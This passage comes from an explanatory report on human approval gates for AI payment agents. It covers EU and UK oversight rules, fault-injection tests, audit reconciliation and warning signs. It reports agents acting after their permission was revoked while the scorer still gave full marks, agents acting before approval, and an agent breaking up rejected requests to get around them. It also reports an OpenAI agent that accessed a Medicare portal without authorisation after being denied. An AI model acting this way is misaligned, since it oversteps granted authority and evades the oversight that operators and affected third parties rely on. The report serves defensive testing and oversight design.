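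Deleting the email also removes evidence. Nobody can then use it to repeat the gate's decision, and the digest proves only that the gate had some particular text. Errico's requirement that receipts contain the context at the time of the decision conflicts with Sahu's advice. A reasonable compromise is to put a digest of the context in the receipt and keep the context itself until the period for legal claims has passed. The firm should send only digests to an outside log, because it may be unable to take back what it sends.

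### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for records and oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must allow events to be recorded automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 does not require signatures, chains or a record of each approval. Its closest equivalent to an approval record applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match.

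Article 14 requires the people overseeing a system to be able to understand it, disregard its output and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias. *Deployers*, the firms that use a high-risk system, must provide competent human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A firm that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the log of a March payment in September, just before its auditor asked about invoice 7731. Bookkeeping rules in many countries require firms to keep payment records for much longer, so the firm should keep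 its receipts for at least as long as its invoices.

These duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). An agent that decides which people get a loan probably falls into one of these areas, but one that pays suppliers' invoices doesn't obviously do so.

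In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, published examples of good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples create no new requirements. But under existing rules, firms remain responsible for the AI they use. The FCA wants meaningful human oversight instead of "a box-ticking exercise", in the words of the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). It found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving new uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. To avoid such gaps, a firm that lets an agent handle payments needs to record why it did so, because receipts for individual payments don't show this.

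Refusals may soon matter more to regulators. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The FCA's Jessica Rusu called near-miss reporting for agents a "regulatory priority". One rejected invoice is probably not significant, but 50 similar rejections in a month might be. A firm that stores receipts only for completed payments could not count them.

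The FCA has since asked financial firms to prepare for customers who use agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, these firms should work out how to tell whether they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and what consents are in place, and consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs. If the bank asks about invoice 7731, the firm can send the manager's signed approval and the receipt, with the auditor's statement to show that both existed in March.

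## Testing whether the system works

The gate for invoice 7731 may look correct in design and still fail when a server crashes or a clerk edits a record at the wrong moment. The firm can cause such crashes and edits on purpose before it connects its real bank account. To do this, it needs a copy of the system and a *test bank*, a program that accepts orders as the bank would and keeps its own list of them.

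### Eight tests for the gate

Each test starts from a valid payment of €12,400. In all but the last, the manager approves it at 14:05.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Orders at the test bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered amount | Changes the amount to €12,000 after the approval | The digests differ, and the payment returns to "proposed" | 0 |
| Expired approval | Holds the gate back until 14:21 | The gate refuses and records "expired" | 0 |
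| Second use | Presents the same approval twice at the same instant | The gate accepts one and refuses the other | 1 |
| Unqualified approver | Replaces the manager's signature with a clerk's genuine one | The gate refuses, although the signature is valid | 0 |
| Changed policy | Lowers the manager's limit to €10,000 after she approves | The gate refuses and sends the request to the director | 0 |
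| Supplier record edited while waiting | Changes the account in one run and the postcode in another | The new account sends the payment back to the manager, and the new postcode changes nothing | 0, then 1 |
| Crash between payment and receipt | Stops the gate after the bank accepts the order | The gate restarts, finds the payment and writes the receipt | 1 |
| Restart with requests pending | Restarts every server before the manager answers | The request is still open, with the same call and deadline | 0 |

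A gate that refused everything would pass five of these tests, so the firm also needs the ones in which a payment should go through. The tester should also check the reason for each refusal, since a gate might refuse the expired approval only because somebody mistyped the account number.

The count in the last column has to come from the test bank, because a faulty gate may also keep faulty records. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several machines, shows what a test can miss without such a count. Its developers crashed an agent just after an outside service had saved the third of six steps. All 24 runs eventually produced the right output, but the service had 174 entries instead of the expected 144 (24 runs of six steps).

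Automatic scoring can be just as misleading. Santos-Grueiro withdrew an agent's permission just before its first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it only compares the final database with the correct one. Language models are also unreliable judges. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people confirmed 11 cases in which an agent had acted too early, and model judges about as capable as GPT-4.1 passed 9 to 11 of them.

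The test with an edited record matters most for firms that build on a ready-made framework. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands coding framework both run an approved call without rereading the approval or checking outside facts. In 23 LangChain runs, a check added at the moment of each write refused 28 writes that went through without it.

Restart behavior also depends on the framework. According to LangChain's documentation, a paused LangGraph program resumes from the beginning of the step in which it stopped and repeats anything it did there before the pause. If that step emails the supplier before asking for approval, the supplier gets two emails. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a mode without stored state that gives no guarantees about restarts or repeated execution. OpenAI's *human in the loop* explains that "always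 approve" decisions survive when a developer saves a paused run and resumes it later. The tester should therefore save a paused run, revoke the permission and resume the run to see whether the old permission comes back.

Restoring a backup carries a similar risk. According to *Always-On Agents*, a restart can revive authority that an agent has already used. If the firm restores last night's database, approvals used today may look unused, so the gate should check its records against the bank's list before it accepts any of these approvals.

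Two more tests are worth adding. In one, the tester tries to reach the bank from the agent's computer without going through the gate, which should fail every time. In the other, the tester stops the ledger from accepting entries, for example by filling its disk. When *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* injected such faults, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence. That seems right for payments, provided the gate also stops sending new orders until somebody repairs the ledger.

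### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tester alters 300 approved payments and the gate refuses them all. If the gate wrongly accepted 1% of such alterations, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A higher error rate would make the result even less likely, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

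The limit applies only to the kind of alteration tested. If all 300 tests changed the amount, they provide no evidence about a request that contains the account number twice. Comparing digests also gives the same answer every time, so the firm learns very little from the 300th changed amount. Thirty tests that cover every field and several ways of writing the same value would probably find more faults.

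People need a different test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how financial firms can document the limits of their agents, recommends planting errors. The reviewer receives a proposal with a serious mistake, and the software blocks the action whatever she decides. The manager should know that the firm does this, but not when, and the ledger should mark the planted payments so that auditors don't mistake them for real ones.

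If she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her observed rate is 90%, but her true rate may lie anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so she could be missing nearly one error in three. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 82% to 95%, but that test would take about two years at one planted error a week. She may also do worse against a real fraudster, who has more time to prepare a convincing invoice than the colleague who plants the errors.

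These calculations assume that the tests are independent, and repeated runs of a few cases are not. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* reports 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, all built from the same 24 cases. In one comparison, the simplest setup repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full system in none. If the trials were independent, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. When the results are grouped by case, the full system did better in eight cases and tied in four, which chance would produce about once in 128 attempts. The paper gives both calculations and warns against treating the trials as hundreds of separate cases.

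The gate needs its own test even when the model does well. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models acted without asking in 2 of 600 cases where a standing policy required approval. That is impressive, but with eight payments requiring approval each working day, the same rate would mean an unapproved payment about every seven or eight weeks.

### Comparing the ledger with the bank

Once the system is live, the firm can compare its ledger with the real bank's list of payments instead of counting orders at a test bank. Suppose the bank lists 1,000 payments over six months and the ledger holds 994 receipts for completed payments. At least six payments either bypassed the gate or lost their receipts. There may be more, because a receipt for a payment the bank never made would offset a missing receipt in the total.

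The firm can find out what happened to each one as follows:

1. Match payments with receipts by the bank's reference number, then compare the amounts and accounts. Payments made close to midnight may appear on the next day's list.
2. For each unmatched payment, look for the attempt that the gate records before it sends an order. If the attempt is there, the gate sent the payment and then lost the outcome. It can now write the missing receipt.
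3. If there is no attempt, ask the bank which login or key released the payment. An employee's login means that somebody paid by hand, and the firm can ask that person why.
4. If the bank names the gate's own key, somebody either used the key outside the gate or deleted the entry. A deletion should break the chain of receipts or conflict with the auditor's daily statement. If both are intact, the firm should assume that the key has leaked and replace it immediately.

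Software can do the second step by itself after a crash. In one set of restarts reported in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recovery took a median of about one second on the slower machine. A bank may take much longer to answer, but the firm should still compare the lists every day so that it has some chance of stopping a bad payment.

For other actions, the firm needs another independent list, such as the mail server's record of sent messages, to compare with the gate's own list.

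### Warning signs in operation

An approval gate can pass every test even when people approve actions by reflex, which makes the agent more autonomous in practice than the firm has documented. Hsu and colleagues propose that firms track how long approvals take, how often approvers edit or reject actions, and how well approvers do on a sample of reviews.

The signs below can all have harmless causes, so each needs a check. An *emergency exception* lets someone release a payment without the usual approval when nobody entitled to approve it is available.

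| Warning sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made in seconds | Routine payments to familiar accounts | Payments to changed accounts, where the phone call alone takes minutes |
| No refusals for weeks | Every proposal was fine | Whether the manager catches a planted error |
| Growing standing grants | More business | The most the agent could pay under all grants, compared with what it does pay |
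| Rejected requests returning in smaller parts | The supplier now delivers in instalments | The total of later requests for the same supplier, account or order |
| More emergency exceptions | The manager and her deputy were both ill | Each exception, the next day, by somebody who did not use it |

Whether a run without refusals is suspicious depends on how many bad payments the firm expects. A manager who reviews eight payments a day reviews 160 in four working weeks. If 2% of them deserved refusal, a careful manager would have only about a 4% chance of refusing none in that time. If 0.2% did, the chance would be about 73%, and a month without refusals would be normal.

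An agent can resubmit a rejected request in smaller parts even when no fraud is involved. Infosecurity Magazine warns that agents should not treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. The gate can help by linking a new request to the rejected one and showing the manager both, with the combined total.

A rise in emergency exceptions often means that the normal route is too slow. Forbidding them could then push employees to pay by hand, so the firm should first find out why employees use the exceptions.

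### Actions that never reach the gate

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files after the portal had denied it certain information. OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

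OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The case shows that an approval record can miss some of an agent's actions, because it covers only those that software routes through the gate. It is not evidence that an approval step failed, since the press accounts do not describe one for this agent. In the firm's four classes, reading runs silently, so if the payments agent requested a file from somebody else's website, the manager would not see the request and the approval ledger would not record it. Comparing the ledger with the website's access log would not help much either, because the log belongs to the website's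 owner.

The firm can narrow this gap by sending all the agent's internet traffic through a single point that allows only listed addresses and logs each request. It can also have the software stop the task and alert an employee when an outside system refuses access. The tester can check that the software does this by using a page on the firm's own server that always returns "access denied".

Infosecurity Magazine suggests a broader exercise: a team picks one agent and one important action it took in the past week, then explains that action using only existing records. The team has to show who the agent was, what it was allowed to do, why this action was permitted, what the agent had read beforehand, and how to stop the agent and reconstruct the sequence. For invoice 7731, the receipt and the authorization record cover the first three. The rest depends on whether the firm kept the emails and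 documents the agent read, and whether anyone has practised shutting the agent down.

### Evidence from working firms

No published field study appears to compare errors, delays or losses with and without staged approval. Firms do review agents' work on a large scale. Hsu and colleagues cite Stripe, a payments company, which reports merging more than 1,300 human-reviewed, agent-written code changes a week. Review can therefore keep up with a lot of work, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes it catches.

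The closest comparison is a benchmark in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Its agents, which ran on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it (both now old), acted too early in 60 of 540 simulated customer-service runs without gates. Of these 60 runs, 58 were among the 300 airline runs and only 2 were among the 240 retail runs, so a gate can prevent far more early actions in some kinds of work than in others. The gates did not behave as expected when the researchers switched them on, so a firm should measure what its own gate prevents instead of assuming a benefit.

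Other studies leave out the comparison a firm would want. Yan's experiment compared three ways of asking for approval but had no group without approval. The tests of Cordon used workflows that its designers wrote, and *Guarded Commits* was not compared with any approval system in use. None of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined measured how well a system reverses an agent's outside effects once the agent's authority has lapsed.

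Losses are hard for one firm to study because fraud is rare. A firm that makes eight payments a day makes about 2,000 a year. If one in 2,000 is fraudulent, it would see about one case a year and might need decades to tell whether the gate had made a difference. A company that runs payment agents for thousands of customers could learn much more by introducing the gate to them in random order and comparing wrong payments, losses and waiting times during the rollout. A single firm can at least measure delay, because every payment has one, such as the three days for invoice 7731.
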